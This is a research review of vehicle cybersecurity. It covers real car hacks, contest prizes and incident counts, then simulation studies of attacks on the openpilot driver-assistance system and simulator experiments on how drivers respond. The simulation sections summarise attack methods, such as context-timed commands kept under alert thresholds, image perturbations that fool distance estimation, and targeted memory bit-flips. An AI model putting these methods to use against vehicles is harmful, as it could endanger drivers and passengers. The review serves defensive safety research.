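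Cybernews' *Experts hacked Volkswagen systems to turn up heat and secretly listen* describes a Bluetooth attack on a Volkswagen ID.4 by the firm PCA Cyber Security. The researchers tracked the car, recorded a conversation through the emergency-call microphone, and controlled the heating, wipers and sunroof, but the driver kept control of the steering, brakes and throttle. The attacker had to be within Bluetooth range, and the car or its driver had to accept the connection. Volkswagen denies that customers' safety was ever at risk.

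Volkswagen took 18 months to begin sending updates to the hundreds of thousands of affected cars, whereas Subaru closed its flaw in less than a day. A flaw on a server can expose the whole fleet, but one repair protects every car at once, and owners don't have to do anything. A flaw inside a car remains until that car gets its update.

### What contest entrants broke into

Pwn2Own Automotive is an annual contest that pays researchers for previously unknown flaws in vehicle equipment. In January 2026 it paid $1,047,000 for 76 of them (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*). This total is weak evidence of how easily an intruder can control a car, because most of the entries were attacks on chargers and separately sold media units from Alpine, Kenwood and Sony. The only successful entry against a Tesla car system came from the French company Synacktiv, which broke into the infotainment system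 through a USB port and won $35,000 (Childs, 2026).

The contest rules of the organiser, the Zero Day Initiative, offered far more for reaching the systems that drive the car:

| Tesla target | Prize |
|---|---|
| Infotainment system, by USB | $35,000 |
| Extra prize for controlling any CAN bus | $100,000 |
| Control of the chassis CAN bus | $300,000 |
| Autopilot computer, fully remote | $400,000 |
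| Autopilot computer, fully remote with unrestricted privileges | $500,000 |

Synacktiv's award equalled the basic infotainment prize, so it did not include the extra payment for reaching a CAN bus. The published results list no award for the chassis bus or Autopilot.

The unclaimed prizes are weak evidence that these targets are hard to reach. Contestants got at most three attempts of ten minutes each, and the results don't show what researchers who never entered could have done. The targets were bench units, the car's electronics laid out on a table, so even a winning entry would not have shown what happens to a moving car with a driver in it.

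### How many reached the steering or brakes

The table leaves out the contest, since nobody was driving.

| Case | Way in | Furthest result | What a driver could still do | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University test car, 2010–11 | Diagnostic port, later Bluetooth and cellular | Brakes applied or disabled in motion | Steer | Nearly five years |
| Jeep Cherokee, 2015 | Cellular link | Transmission disabled on a highway, brakes at low speed | Steer and brake in the highway test | Recall and a block by the carrier |
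| Kia, 2024 | Dealer website | Tracking, locks, remote start | Drive normally | About two months |
| Subaru, disclosed 2025 | Staff portal | Tracking, locks, remote start | Drive normally | About 16 hours |
| Nissan Leaf, 2025 | Bluetooth | Steering wheel turned in motion | Brake, and perhaps resist the wheel | None announced at disclosure |
| Volkswagen ID.4, 2026 | Bluetooth | Tracking, eavesdropping, cabin functions | Drive normally | Updates after 18 months |
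| Two unnamed makers, 2026 | Login servers | Tracking, locks, remote start | Drive normally | About two hours |

In three of the seven cases, the intruders reached the steering or brakes of a moving car, and all three were demonstrations by researchers. Because these seven are prominent cases, the proportion does not show how often such attacks succeed.

None of the seven altered the model that decides how the car drives. The Tencent researchers who had misled Autopilot with white stickers came closer in an earlier intrusion. In 2019, they reported that they had also remotely taken over the Autopilot computer of a Tesla Model S. They steered the car with a game controller by sending commands from that computer, even when Autopilot was off, and did not need to change the model's output. An intruder with this much access has little reason to tamper with the model, except to make an attack look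 like an ordinary driving error.

### What the incident counts measure

News reports often cite a much larger figure from the security company Upstream (2026), which counted 494 publicly reported cyber incidents in 2025 in what it calls automotive and smart mobility. This category includes companies and online services as well as cars. About 67% of the incidents involved cloud systems or telematics, the equipment that connects a car to its maker. Ransom-related incidents made up 44%, or about 217. A ransom attack that locked a parts supplier's office computers would presumably count as one incident, as would an intrusion that turned a car's steering wheel on a highway.

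Of the incidents, 68% led to data or privacy breaches and 34% disrupted a service or business, with some doing both. These headline figures do not show how many incidents affected the steering or brakes. TechTime's *Model Poisoning and AI Manipulation* (2026) mentions "system control" as another outcome but gives no number for it, and the term could cover anything from door locks to brakes. Upstream also reports that 61% of the incidents had the potential to affect thousands to millions of vehicles, devices or other "mobility assets", but this figure does not show how many were actually affected.

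VicOne's *2026 Automotive Cybersecurity Report* (2026), from a rival security company, gives 610 cases for the same year, 23% more than Upstream. VicOne found that nearly 40% of attacks targeted systems inside vehicles, which is hard to reconcile with Upstream's emphasis on the cloud unless the two companies classify incidents differently. Both sell security products to the industry, and Upstream's backers include BMW, Hyundai, Volvo Group and an investment fund run by Renault, Nissan and Mitsubishi, according to WardsAuto (2026). These interests don't make the figures false, but the companies benefit when the threat looks large.

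Other figures count flaws instead of attacks. Chip.pl describes a Swedish study of 413 automotive software flaws reported from 2022 to 2024. The share found in mobile apps, web services and cloud systems had nearly tripled compared with a decade earlier. This fits the Kia and Subaru cases, but the count may include flaws that were repaired before any criminal found them.

The published totals can't be used to calculate a rate of dangerous attacks, because they don't include the number of intrusions that reached a car's controls, or the number of cars or miles driven to divide it by. The totals are also incomplete, and ThaiCERT's *As Vehicles Become Computers, Researchers Warn Ransomware Is Targeting Not Only Automakers* (2026) describes the 494 incidents as likely to be a small fraction of those that occurred. According to TechTime, the total nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025, but better reporting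 could explain some of that rise.

### Crashes blamed on intruders

None of the disclosures and industry summaries discussed here attributes a crash on a public road to a malicious intrusion. The Kia and Subaru disclosures also state that nobody had exploited the flaws maliciously. But these sources do not include a search of crash databases, court files, insurance claims or news archives, so they cannot rule out such a crash.

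Attacks meant to cause a crash are probably rare, because criminals can make money from stolen data, stolen cars and ransoms but not from a crash. Someone who wants to injure a particular person would still have a motive, though, and a single attack of that kind might never appear in an industry count. It could also be hard to recognise, because investigators would have to examine the car's network messages or the maker's server logs to tell it from a steering fault or a driver's mistake.

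## Computer simulations of attacks with a modelled driver

The physical tests left out the driver's response, and too few intrusions have been reported to show how drivers respond. In a computer simulation, researchers can crash a car thousands of times and include a modelled driver, a set of rules for when a person would notice an error and what they would do. Two studies of openpilot, from 2022 and 2025, provide most of the evidence. In both, steering errors left the driver the least time to respond, but the share of accidents that the modelled driver prevented depended heavily on its rules.

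### The simulated car, road and driver

These simulations run the real code of openpilot, a driver-assistance system. A simulator draws the road, sends openpilot the images a car's camera would record, and moves the simulated car according to openpilot's commands. The researchers then inject an error and record whether the car enters a dangerous state or has an accident. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) describes an early use of the method, with 5,640 runs.

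The modelled driver reacts to a list of cues, such as a warning or unexpected acceleration. When a cue appears, the driver waits for a fixed reaction time, normally 2.5 seconds, and then brakes hard or steers back.

| | 2022 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Openpilot 0.8.9 | Openpilot 0.9.7 |
| Car's initial speed | 60 mph | 50 mph |
| Where the error enters | Commands to the accelerator, brakes and steering | The model's estimated distance and desired curvature |
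| What the driver notices | Warnings, commands beyond fixed limits, speed more than 10% above the cruise setting | Warnings, unexpected acceleration, speeding, a gap shorter than a car length, a car cutting in, less than 0.5 metres to a lane line |
| Automatic emergency braking | None | Off, using corrupted data, or using an independent sensor |

### Errors in the commands

In the 2022 study, Zhou and colleagues altered openpilot's commands on their way to the car's controls. The car approached a slower vehicle from 50, 70 or 100 metres away. The altered commands made the car speed up, slow down, steer to one side, or steer while speeding up or slowing down. The researchers ran 1,440 simulations of each main attack strategy.

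The most effective strategy attacked at vulnerable moments, such as when the gap to the vehicle ahead was short, and kept every command within openpilot's own limits. It led to a dangerous state in 83.4% of runs, and the car hit something in 44.5%. Openpilot gave an alert in only 4 of the 1,201 dangerous runs. When the errors started at random times and lasted for random periods of up to 2.5 seconds, 39.8% of runs became dangerous.

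The modelled driver prevented only one hazard in the context-timed runs. Errors that pushed the car out of its lane became dangerous after 1.3 to 1.5 seconds on average, about a second before the driver could act. Acceleration errors took 5 seconds on average, twice the driver's reaction time, but the driver almost never noticed the attack because it was designed to stay below every threshold that the modelled driver responds to. A real driver would probably have seen the gap to the vehicle ahead shrinking, but the model's rules don't include that cue. The 83.4% is therefore close to what the simulation would show with no driver.

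Zhou and colleagues also tested stronger commands, which the modelled driver could notice. The table shows the number of dangerous runs out of 240 for each type of error. The figures without a driver can be calculated from the other columns.

| Error | Without a driver | Prevented by the driver | New hazards | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up | 240 | 200 | 160 | 200 |
| Slowing down | 240 | 141 | 0 | 99 |
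| Steering left | 187 | 0 | 0 | 187 |
| Steering right | 240 | 0 | 0 | 240 |
| Speeding up and steering | 240 | 0 | 0 | 240 |
| Slowing down and steering | 240 | 170 | 68 | 138 |
| All | 1,387 | 511 | 228 | 1,104 |

The modelled driver prevented 37% of the hazards but introduced new ones, so the net reduction was 20%. The car might brake for the vehicle ahead and then stop in its lane or hit something at the roadside. When the error made the car speed up, the driver prevented 200 of 240 collisions, but 120 runs still ended in a collision, so about 80 of those were new. When the error made the car slow down and steer, 17 accidents occurred with the driver and none without.

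Some of these new hazards may come from the driver model, because its braking formula has no term for releasing the pedal. Most people would ease off the brake once the gap had opened again.

The steering results also depend on the road. Errors to the left caused fewer hazards than errors to the right because the car started on a left-hand bend, in a lane near the right-hand guardrail.

The simulation stops the attack as soon as the driver takes over, which probably makes the driver look more effective than a real one would be. A real intruder with access to the steering commands could keep sending false ones while the driver was trying to correct the car.

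### Errors in distance and curvature

Chen and colleagues tested the car in six situations. In the first four, the vehicle ahead held a steady 30 mph, sped up, slowed down, or braked suddenly to a stop. In the fifth, another car cut in, and in the sixth, the nearer of two vehicles ahead changed lanes. The car started either 60 or 230 metres behind the vehicle ahead. They ran each combination of situation and distance ten times for each of three types of error, so each configuration of protections had 360 runs, or 120 per type.

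The first type of error made the vehicle ahead seem further away. It added 10 metres to the model's distance when the true distance was below 80 metres, 15 metres when it was below 25, and 38 metres when it was below 20. The second type shifted the desired curvature by 3% while the car crossed a simulated patch on the road, which changed the steering angle by up to 10°. The third type combined the two.

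Without protections, all 360 runs ended in an accident. The researchers count leaving the lane as an accident even if the car hits nothing. Distance errors caused a collision with the vehicle ahead in 82.5% of runs. In the rest, the car left its lane, for example because it took a bend too fast.

Openpilot also had accidents in 12 of 120 runs without any attack. Ten of these happened when the vehicle ahead braked to a stop. Some of the accidents in the attack runs would therefore probably have happened without the attack, and preventing those also counts as a success for a protection.

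The table gives the share of accidents that each configuration prevented.

| Protection | Distance error | Curvature error | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40.00% | 48.33% | 69.17% |
| Driver and command checks | 45.00% | 45.83% | 38.33% |
| Driver, checks and emergency braking with corrupted data | 50.83% | 47.27% | 50.00% |
| Driver, checks and emergency braking with an independent sensor | 100% | 53.33% | 51.67% |
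| Emergency braking alone, corrupted data | 19.17% | 40.00% | 25.83% |
| Emergency braking alone, independent sensor | 100% | 40.83% | 41.67% |
| Learned recovery controller | 32.50% | 40.00% | 23.08% |

The clearest result is that emergency braking prevented every accident caused by a distance error when it had its own sensor, but only 19.17% of them when it used the same corrupted distance as the cruise control.

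Emergency braking also prevented about 40% of accidents from curvature errors, although it does not steer. In these runs the car was accelerating towards the vehicle ahead, so the brakes triggered and stopped the car before it left the lane. Emergency braking would not prevent these accidents on an empty road, where no vehicle would trigger it.

Surprisingly, the driver prevented the most accidents when both errors occurred together. Two errors may give the driver more cues that something is wrong, but Chen and colleagues do not test this explanation.

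The published results contain a mistake in the row for the driver alone with distance errors, where forward collisions (51.17%), lane departures (0.83%) and prevented accidents (40%) add up to only 92%. The first figure probably has a wrong digit, since 59.17% (71 of 120 runs) would bring the total to 100%. The 40% is probably correct because it also appears in a separate table of reaction times. A few other percentages, such as 47.27%, don't correspond to a whole number of runs out of 120, perhaps because some runs did not finish.

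### When braking overrides the driver

For combined errors, the driver alone prevented 69.17% of accidents, but adding command checks and emergency braking lowered this to 50% or 51.67%, depending on the sensor. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the order of priority, in which emergency braking overrides the driver and the command checks come last. If the brakes come on while the car is drifting out of its lane, the driver's steering correction may never take effect.

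Some of the results fit this explanation. With an independent sensor, emergency braking came on in 41.67% of runs and the driver steered in 12.5%, compared with 32.5% when the driver was the only protection.

Priority alone cannot account for the whole drop, though. With the driver and command checks, the prevention rate was only 38.33%, and adding emergency braking raised it by more than 10 percentage points. The result for the configuration with corrupted data is also hard to explain by priority alone. Emergency braking came on in 15 of its 120 runs, but the configuration prevented 23 fewer accidents than the driver alone.

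The command checks seem to have somehow interfered with the driver. The driver steered equally often with and without them, but the average time recorded for a steering correction rose from 0.93 seconds without them to 3.16 seconds with them. The checks had little effect when only one error was present, and Chen and colleagues do not explain why the result differed with two.

Even for curvature errors alone, the protections helped each other less than a simple calculation suggests. The driver missed 51.67% of accidents and emergency braking with an independent sensor missed 59.17%. If these failures were unrelated, the two together would miss

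$$0.5167 \times 0.5917 \approx 31\%$$

and prevent 69%. The configuration with both of them and the command checks prevented 53.33%. They may have interfered with each other, or they may mostly have prevented the same accidents.

Giving the driver priority over emergency braking might help with steering errors, but for distance errors, emergency braking with its own sensor prevented all the accidents, while the driver prevented 40%. During a silent failure, the car can't detect which kind of error has occurred. A designer could instead separate steering from braking, so that the driver keeps the steering and the car applies the harder of the driver's braking and the emergency system's. Neither study tests this arrangement. Drivers in production cars can normally steer during automatic braking, so the conflict in the simulation may be worse than on the road.

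### Faster and slower drivers

Chen and colleagues repeated the runs with the driver as the only protection, varying the reaction time from 1 to 3.5 seconds. The table shows the share of accidents the driver prevented.

| Reaction time | Distance error | Curvature error | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 53.33% | 77.50% | 70.83% |
| 1.5 s | 55.00% | 55.83% | 70.00% |
| 2.0 s | 55.00% | 58.11% | 68.33% |
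| 2.5 s | 40.00% | 48.33% | 69.17% |
| 3.0 s | 43.33% | 52.50% | 60.83% |
| 3.5 s | 41.67% | 40.00% | 53.33% |

A fast reaction helped most against curvature errors, where increasing the driver's reaction time from 1 to 1.5 seconds reduced the prevention rate by more than 20 percentage points. Some smaller differences are probably due to chance. For example, a driver who took 3 seconds to react did slightly better against two of the errors than one who took 2.5, but with 120 runs, a rate near 50% can easily vary by 4 or 5 percentage points.

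For distance errors, even a one-second reaction prevented only about half the accidents, likely because the cues come late. One cue is a gap shorter than a car length, but a car closing at 20 mph covers 5 metres in about 0.6 seconds. A driver who first notices the problem at that point will be too late even with a one-second reaction. In the timing condition, the noticing time therefore matters more here than the reaction time.

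Very slippery roads also reduced the chance of a rescue. With the driver, command checks and emergency braking that relied on corrupted data, halving the road's friction made little difference. At a quarter of normal friction, roughly that of ice, the prevention rate fell from 47.27% to 18.33% for curvature errors and from 50.83% to 43.33% for distance errors.

### A learned recovery controller

Chen and colleagues compared these protections with a small neural network that takes over when openpilot behaves strangely. They trained it on driving without injected errors. It uses the last 0.2 seconds of data on speed, distance, lane position and earlier commands to predict what the accelerator and steering should do next.

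The system compares this prediction with openpilot's actual command. At each step it adds the difference $\delta$ to a running total $S$ and subtracts a small allowance $b$ for ordinary disagreement:

$$S_{t+1} = \max(0,\; S_t + \delta_t - b_t)$$

If the total disagreement exceeds a threshold, the network drives until the two agree again. Because the total builds up over time, a brief disagreement has little effect.

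The controller prevented 32.5% of accidents from distance errors, 40% from curvature errors and 23.08% from both. For distance errors, it cut collisions with the vehicle ahead from 82.5% of runs to 1.67%. But the car left its lane in 65.83% of runs, up from 17.5%, because the network was bad at keeping it centred.

The researchers assumed that the controller had clean data from independent sensors. Emergency braking with the same clean data did much better against distance errors. The network was a basic version built for comparison, so its scores are weak evidence of what a better-trained controller could achieve.

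### How realistic is a fixed reaction time?

The 2.5-second reaction time is an average from road-safety guidance. Sato and colleagues trace it to a California handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and 0.75 to 1 second to act. British guidance uses 3 seconds. These figures are for braking, but Sato and colleagues apply them to steering because a driver using lane centering is no longer actively steering.

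Real reaction times vary much more than the simulated range of 1 to 3.5 seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of takeover studies, reports means from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72. That is close to the simulated value of 2.5 seconds, but using a single average can still distort the result. If 40% of drivers react in 1 second and 60% in 3.5 seconds, the average is also 2.5 seconds, but according to the reaction-time table they would prevent 55% of accidents from curvature errors, compared with 48.33% if every driver took 2.5 seconds. In the 2022 study, the modelled driver prevented none of the hazards from steering errors, but some of the fast drivers would have started to correct the steering before the car reached a dangerous state.

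The modelled driver is also never asleep or looking at a phone. In the 2022 study, an anomaly lasting 10 milliseconds was enough to attract the simulated driver's attention. If real drivers were watching the road in 80% of attacks, the 40% prevention rate for distance errors would fall to 32%.

A real driver may do better than the modelled one in other ways. A real driver can see brake lights ahead, become suspicious before a threshold is crossed, or steer around a stopped vehicle. The modelled driver keeps the steering angle the same when braking for a vehicle ahead.

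These errors don't reliably cancel out, so the prevention rates are poor estimates of how many accidents real drivers would prevent. Comparisons within one study are more useful, because the driver's rules stay the same. They still don't measure how often an attack would produce a wrong distance or curvature, because Chen and colleagues insert the wrong values directly.

### Changing what the driver can notice

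In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023) varied the driver's alertness instead of the reaction time. Their simulated attacker adds a faint pattern to the camera images, which makes openpilot overestimate the distance to the vehicle ahead. If the pattern is strong enough, the modelled driver can notice it on the system's screen.

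With emergency braking off and a normally alert driver, 82.6% of attacks ended in a collision. The researchers then made the driver more sensitive by lowering the pattern strength that triggers a response. At the most sensitive setting, the driver prevented every collision. At twice that threshold, 20.4% of attacks ended in a collision, and at three times the threshold or more, 82.6% did again. The collision rate therefore depended heavily on the assumed threshold. In a survey of 30 people, the patterns were almost impossible to see, so the most sensitive settings are unrealistic.

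The study also tested the effect of shared sensors. The researchers recorded the accelerator and brake commands that the camera attack produced, then injected the same commands directly, without altering the images. In both cases, emergency braking used the same camera as the cruise control. The protections prevented 65.5% of collisions when the images were clean and 17.4% when they were corrupted. Because the commands were the same, the difference came mainly from what emergency braking could detect.

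An independent camera raised the prevention rate under the image attack to only 51.3%, whereas Chen and colleagues later found a rate of 100% for their distance errors. Zhou, Chen and colleagues explain that the image attack changed the car's speed gradually, which delayed emergency braking until there was too little room to stop. An independent sensor helps, but the studies also used different speeds, software versions and simulators, so the 100% figure applies only to Chen and colleagues' set-up.

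The researchers checked the attack on a real Lexus with openpilot installed. With its cruise speed set to 28 mph, the Lexus approached a moving mock-up of a car and hit it even though emergency braking was on. The warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before impact, less than the average reaction time. On the road, the pattern increased the estimated distance by an average of 15.3 metres, which supports the size of the errors in the simulations.

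### Memory faults and newer driver models

Similar errors can start inside the computer. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in the memory that holds openpilot's driving model. Cosmic radiation can cause such flips, and an attacker may be able to cause them deliberately. Two flips in the same place can get past the usual error correction.

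Which bits were flipped mattered far more than how many. Random flips caused almost no more hazards than no flips. When the researchers chose both the bits and the moment, the car followed too closely in 42.25% of 400 runs and left its lane in 76%; some runs had both problems. Flips that steered the car right caused a hazard after 1.32 seconds on average, compared with 4.68 seconds for flips that made it accelerate. A smaller test on openpilot 0.10.3, with flips chosen to cause acceleration, also produced hazards, so the weakness is not limited to the old version.

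These runs had no modelled driver. The 1.32 seconds is close to the steering results from 2022, and a driver with a 2.5-second reaction time would usually react too late. An acceleration error leaves enough time to react if the driver notices it early.

Research on driver misuse also uses fixed cut-offs. *Simulation-Based Application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse* (2025) treats a takeover as late after 1.77 seconds, and a different cut-off could change its probability estimates. It reports that the driver could regain control in 22 test cases, or 44%.

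A newer approach bases the modelled driver on measurements of people. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) used data from 41 volunteers who took over from automation in a full-scale driving simulator, where sensors recorded how they used the pedals and steering wheel in the first seconds. The resulting model lets the driver's mental state change during the takeover instead of using one fixed delay. The volunteers were aged 20 to 35, with an average of 23, and a touchscreen prompted them to take over, whereas an attack or silent failure would give a driver no such prompt.

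## Driving-simulator experiments with real people

In a driving-simulator experiment, a volunteer sits in a car body, or at a steering wheel and pedals, while screens show a computer-generated road. Researchers can stage an attack without endangering anyone and see whether the person notices it, intervenes and then drives well. Many volunteers did nothing, including some who had noticed the attack and had half a minute to respond, whereas the modelled drivers in the previous section always acted once a cue appeared.

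### A ransom demand and a missing turn signal

In *Under pressure*, Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) recruited 38 people for an experiment in a simulated Level 3 car, and 37 finished. The car drove itself along a motorway while they did a word search on a clipboard. In one drive, as the car began to overtake, a message on the touchscreen addressed the participant by name and demanded £200 in Bitcoin to protect their personal data. In another, the turn signals did not come on during an overtake, and the car gave no alert. A third drive had no failure. The car never issued a takeover request, and its steering and speed control worked correctly throughout.

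Nine of the 33 people with recorded data took control after the ransom demand, and six of 32 did after the missing turn signals. Nobody took over in the drive without a failure. The abstract says that drivers took over more often after the ransom demand, but the results section reports no significant difference. The failures did differ in their effect on the word search, which 24 people resumed after the ransom demand and 32 after the missing signals.

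Only one of the six people who took over after the missing signals said they had noticed them. Payre and colleagues suggest that the others may have felt uneasy because the car gave them so little information about what it was doing.

One driver crashed 4.02 seconds after seeing the ransom demand and taking control. The automation was steering properly, so the override was unnecessary, but the driver could not have known whether the intruder had also reached the steering. The timing analysis uses an assumed crash rate of 1% for mistaken overrides to calculate the net value of override. One of the 15 takeovers in this experiment ended in a crash, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 32%. That range is too wide to supply a figure for the calculation, but the experiment does show that an attack on a screen can cause a crash through the driver's response.

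A ransom message also takes the driver's eyes off the road. *Investigating drivers’ responses to cyber-attacks while conducting non-driving related tasks* (Ban and Jeon, 2025) cites a companion paper by Payre's team in which some drivers looked at the message for over 12 seconds, long enough for a car at 60 mph to travel about 320 metres.

### Noticing an attack but not stopping

Drivers of a Level 2 car must supervise it, so they might intervene more often. Aliebrahimi tested this in *Evaluating factors that impact situation awareness and takeover responses during cyberattacks* (2022) with 20 people, who each experienced four attacks in separate drives of about four minutes. She told them to monitor the road and take over if necessary, but didn't mention cybersecurity.

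| Attack | Noticed it | Stopped the car |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing light that blinds the driver and the car's sensors | 19 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Stop sign with stickers, which the car ignores | 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Instrument panel that repeatedly goes dark | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Traffic lights that change every two seconds | 19 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| All four | 72 of 80 | 37 of 80 |

The flashing light came on about 30 seconds before the car would hit a pedestrian, and the driver could avoid the collision only by stopping. All seven people who did not stop had noticed the light. Thirty seconds is twelve times the modelled driver's reaction time, so they had enough time to stop. Colorado State University's *Take the wheel or let the car drive autonomously?* confirms that some participants who left the automation on hit simulated pedestrians and cars.

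Aliebrahimi counts stopping as the safest response to all four attacks. That seems too strict for the attack that darkened the instrument panel, because the car was still driving normally and stopping in a traffic lane can itself cause a crash. In the other three attacks, people stopped in 37 of 60 cases (62%).

The awareness figures are also weak because they come from one multiple-choice question after each drive, and a participant could recognise the right answer without having thought about it on the road. For the stop sign, participants were asked whether they had noticed a physical change to the sign, not whether they had realised that the car was failing to stop. Eight of the 15 people who noticed the stickers failed to stop, while three of the five who missed them stopped anyway, presumably because they saw a stop sign. A supervising driver can correct an error in this way without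 knowing its cause.

In an earlier experiment with ten drivers, *A Simulator Study on Drivers’ Response and Perception Towards Vehicle Cyberattacks* (Zhang, Petit and Roberts, 2019) also found that the response depended on how the attack looked and sounded. Participants identified the problem and acted on it when it had effects they could clearly see and hear. The attacks included a horn that sounded by itself and a loss of control over the vehicle. According to Aliebrahimi's summary, even people who knew what was happening could misjudge the situation.

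### Training and warnings

If many drivers notice an attack but do nothing, teaching them what to do might help. Parker, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?* with 32 people aged 18 to 26, who drove a simulated car by hand. Some had about ten minutes of training, some received warnings during the attacks, some had both and some had neither. All experienced a false siren, false dashboard lights and a car that repeatedly changed lanes by itself.

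Training made drivers much more likely to pull over. Parker and colleagues report the effect as a change of 1.89 in the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Training therefore multiplied the odds of pulling over by

$$e^{1.89} \approx 6.6$$

If 10% of untrained drivers pulled over, for example, about 42% of trained drivers would do so. Each group had only eight people, so the true multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 24. Training combined with warnings had a larger estimated effect, but that estimate was even less precise.

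Warnings alone did not make drivers significantly more likely to pull over, even though drivers looked at the messages. One reason may be that only the lane-change warning told drivers to slow down and prepare to pull over. The warnings for the siren and the dashboard lights said only that comfort and convenience might suffer and that the driver might be distracted.

The warnings also came about five seconds after each attack began, which would be too late for the steering errors in the openpilot simulations.

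Ban and Jeon describe a later experiment, published by Wang and others in 2024, that used the same four groups in a Level 3 car. Training again improved how drivers scanned the road and when they braked, but some drivers ignored or misread the warnings.

Pulling over is not always useful, however. Trained drivers in Parker and colleagues' experiment were more likely to pull over whatever the attack, including the false siren. Some stopped, waited for the siren to end, drove on and pulled over again when it restarted. An attacker could exploit such caution to hold up traffic.

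The trained drivers had also just answered questions such as what they would do if their car changed lanes by itself, and then faced that situation. Petkac (2026), in *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks*, makes a fairer comparison by giving the untrained group in this Old Dominion University experiment a placebo course. The real course used a method called 3M, for mistakes, mentoring and mastery. Drivers who took it looked more often at information relevant to the attack and controlled the car more steadily. Both improvements should help, but neither shows that the drivers would avoid more crashes. It is also unclear how much a driver would remember if an attack came years after the course.

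### Passengers in a robotaxi

A robotaxi passenger may have no controls with which to take over. In *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2026) put 50 people in the front passenger seat of a simulated robotaxi for three rides through a replica of Coventry. One ride was normal. On another, the car changed its route without telling the passenger. On the third, the tablet used for the ride froze and displayed a ransom demand. Passengers then rated the ride on scales from 1 to 5.

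| Rating | Normal ride | Silent route change | Ransom demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 3.78 | 2.64 | 2.29 |
| Trust | 3.42 | 2.79 | 2.62 |
| Perceived risk | 2.57 | 3.50 | 3.71 |
| Intention to use the service | 2.98 | 2.21 | 1.92 |

Both attacks lowered trust by a similar amount, although the route change was silent and the ransom demand was obvious. The paper's text and table give different test statistics for trust, but the difference from the normal ride is clearly significant in both. In another experiment that Ban and Jeon cite, drivers' trust in a Level 3 car stayed low even after a later drive without an attack.

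The tablet also held the SOS button, so the ransom attack probably removed the passenger's way of calling for help. Alam and colleagues collected only questionnaire answers, which do not show how many passengers would have tried to stop the car. Passengers who feel unsafe might well ask for a stop even when the car is driving correctly.

### How long a takeover takes

Far more studies have examined takeovers without an attacker, but most of them give drivers a clear request to take over, so they measure response times under favourable conditions.

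Takeover times vary widely, as the review in the previous section found. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, note that the slow responses form a long tail. They also cite 1,143 cases reported by four vehicle manufacturers, in which takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Those drivers may have been professional testers who were watching the road, which would explain the lack of slow responses.

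A driver also needs time after taking control. Liang and colleagues call this the takeover buffer and define it as

$$t_{\text{buffer}} = t_{\text{available}} - t_{\text{takeover}}$$

One experiment tested 57 drivers aged 18 to 72 in a simulated Level 3 car travelling at 100 km/h. The takeover request came seven seconds, or about 194 metres, before the car would reach a collision in its lane, and the driver had to steer around it. Drivers did best, and felt most comfortable, when they had five to six seconds left after taking over. A driver who takes over after 2.5 seconds would therefore need 7.5 to 8.5 seconds' warning, while one who takes five seconds would need 10 to 11. Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers 10 seconds.

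Giving all drivers much more time to take over can have drawbacks. They may treat a very early request as a false alarm, and in an earlier experiment a nine-second interval led drivers to pay more attention to their other task.

Ban and Jeon measured how people responded to alerts about attacks, rather than to ordinary takeover requests. Their 45 participants sat in a simulated Level 4 car, and each responded to six messages by pressing a pedal. A two-second alarm accompanied every message.

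| What the person was doing | Average response time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 3.79 s | 1.74 s |
| Typing on a laptop | 4.57 s | 1.52 s |
| Typing and playing a spoken word game | 4.62 s | 1.85 s |

If response times varied around these averages in the usual way, about a quarter of the responses in the first group would come within 2.5 seconds, as would roughly a tenth or fewer in the other two. People responded no faster to messages about safety, such as a false speed reading, than to harmless ones, such as a wrong driver's name.

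These times are probably longer than people would take to brake for a visible hazard. Participants had to read about 25 words per message, and pressing the pedal could also mean acknowledging the alert or restarting the screen. However, they knew that a message was coming, and an attacker would be unlikely to trigger an alarm, so drivers could take longer to react to a real attack.

The form of the alert can also affect response times. A 16-person experiment compared alerts that drivers could see, hear or feel. Drivers responded fastest when an alert combined all three, and more slowly when they had a second task. The US National Science Foundation's repository summarises this experiment alongside *A Simulator Study on Drivers’ Response and Perception Towards Vehicle Cyberattacks*.

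### How well people drive afterwards

A driver can take over quickly but badly, for example by braking violently within a second, which may leave the vehicle behind with too little room to stop. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) examined speed and quality separately in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, apparently using the same 57-driver experiment. Drivers who were more aware of their surroundings responded faster. The quality of their driving after taking over depended more on spare capacity, which is the driver's ability minus the demands of the situation.

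Traffic had a large effect on those demands. With the same seven seconds available, drivers in denser traffic braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to a collision. A memory task before the request also reduced the safety margin, but did not significantly change their braking or steering.

The analysis covers 466 of the 513 takeovers. Liang and colleagues excluded 16 because the participant took control too early or forgot to press the button that switched the driving mode. Excluding them is reasonable for comparing response times, but on a real road a driver who forgets to switch modes may have failed to take over at all. The published results could therefore slightly overstate how well the drivers performed.

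Carmakers commonly check whether a driver's hands are on the wheel and eyes are on the road. Both are weak indicators of a safe takeover, according to *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*. A driver may look at the car ahead without yet understanding how fast it is slowing, or may grip the wheel and then steer too far.

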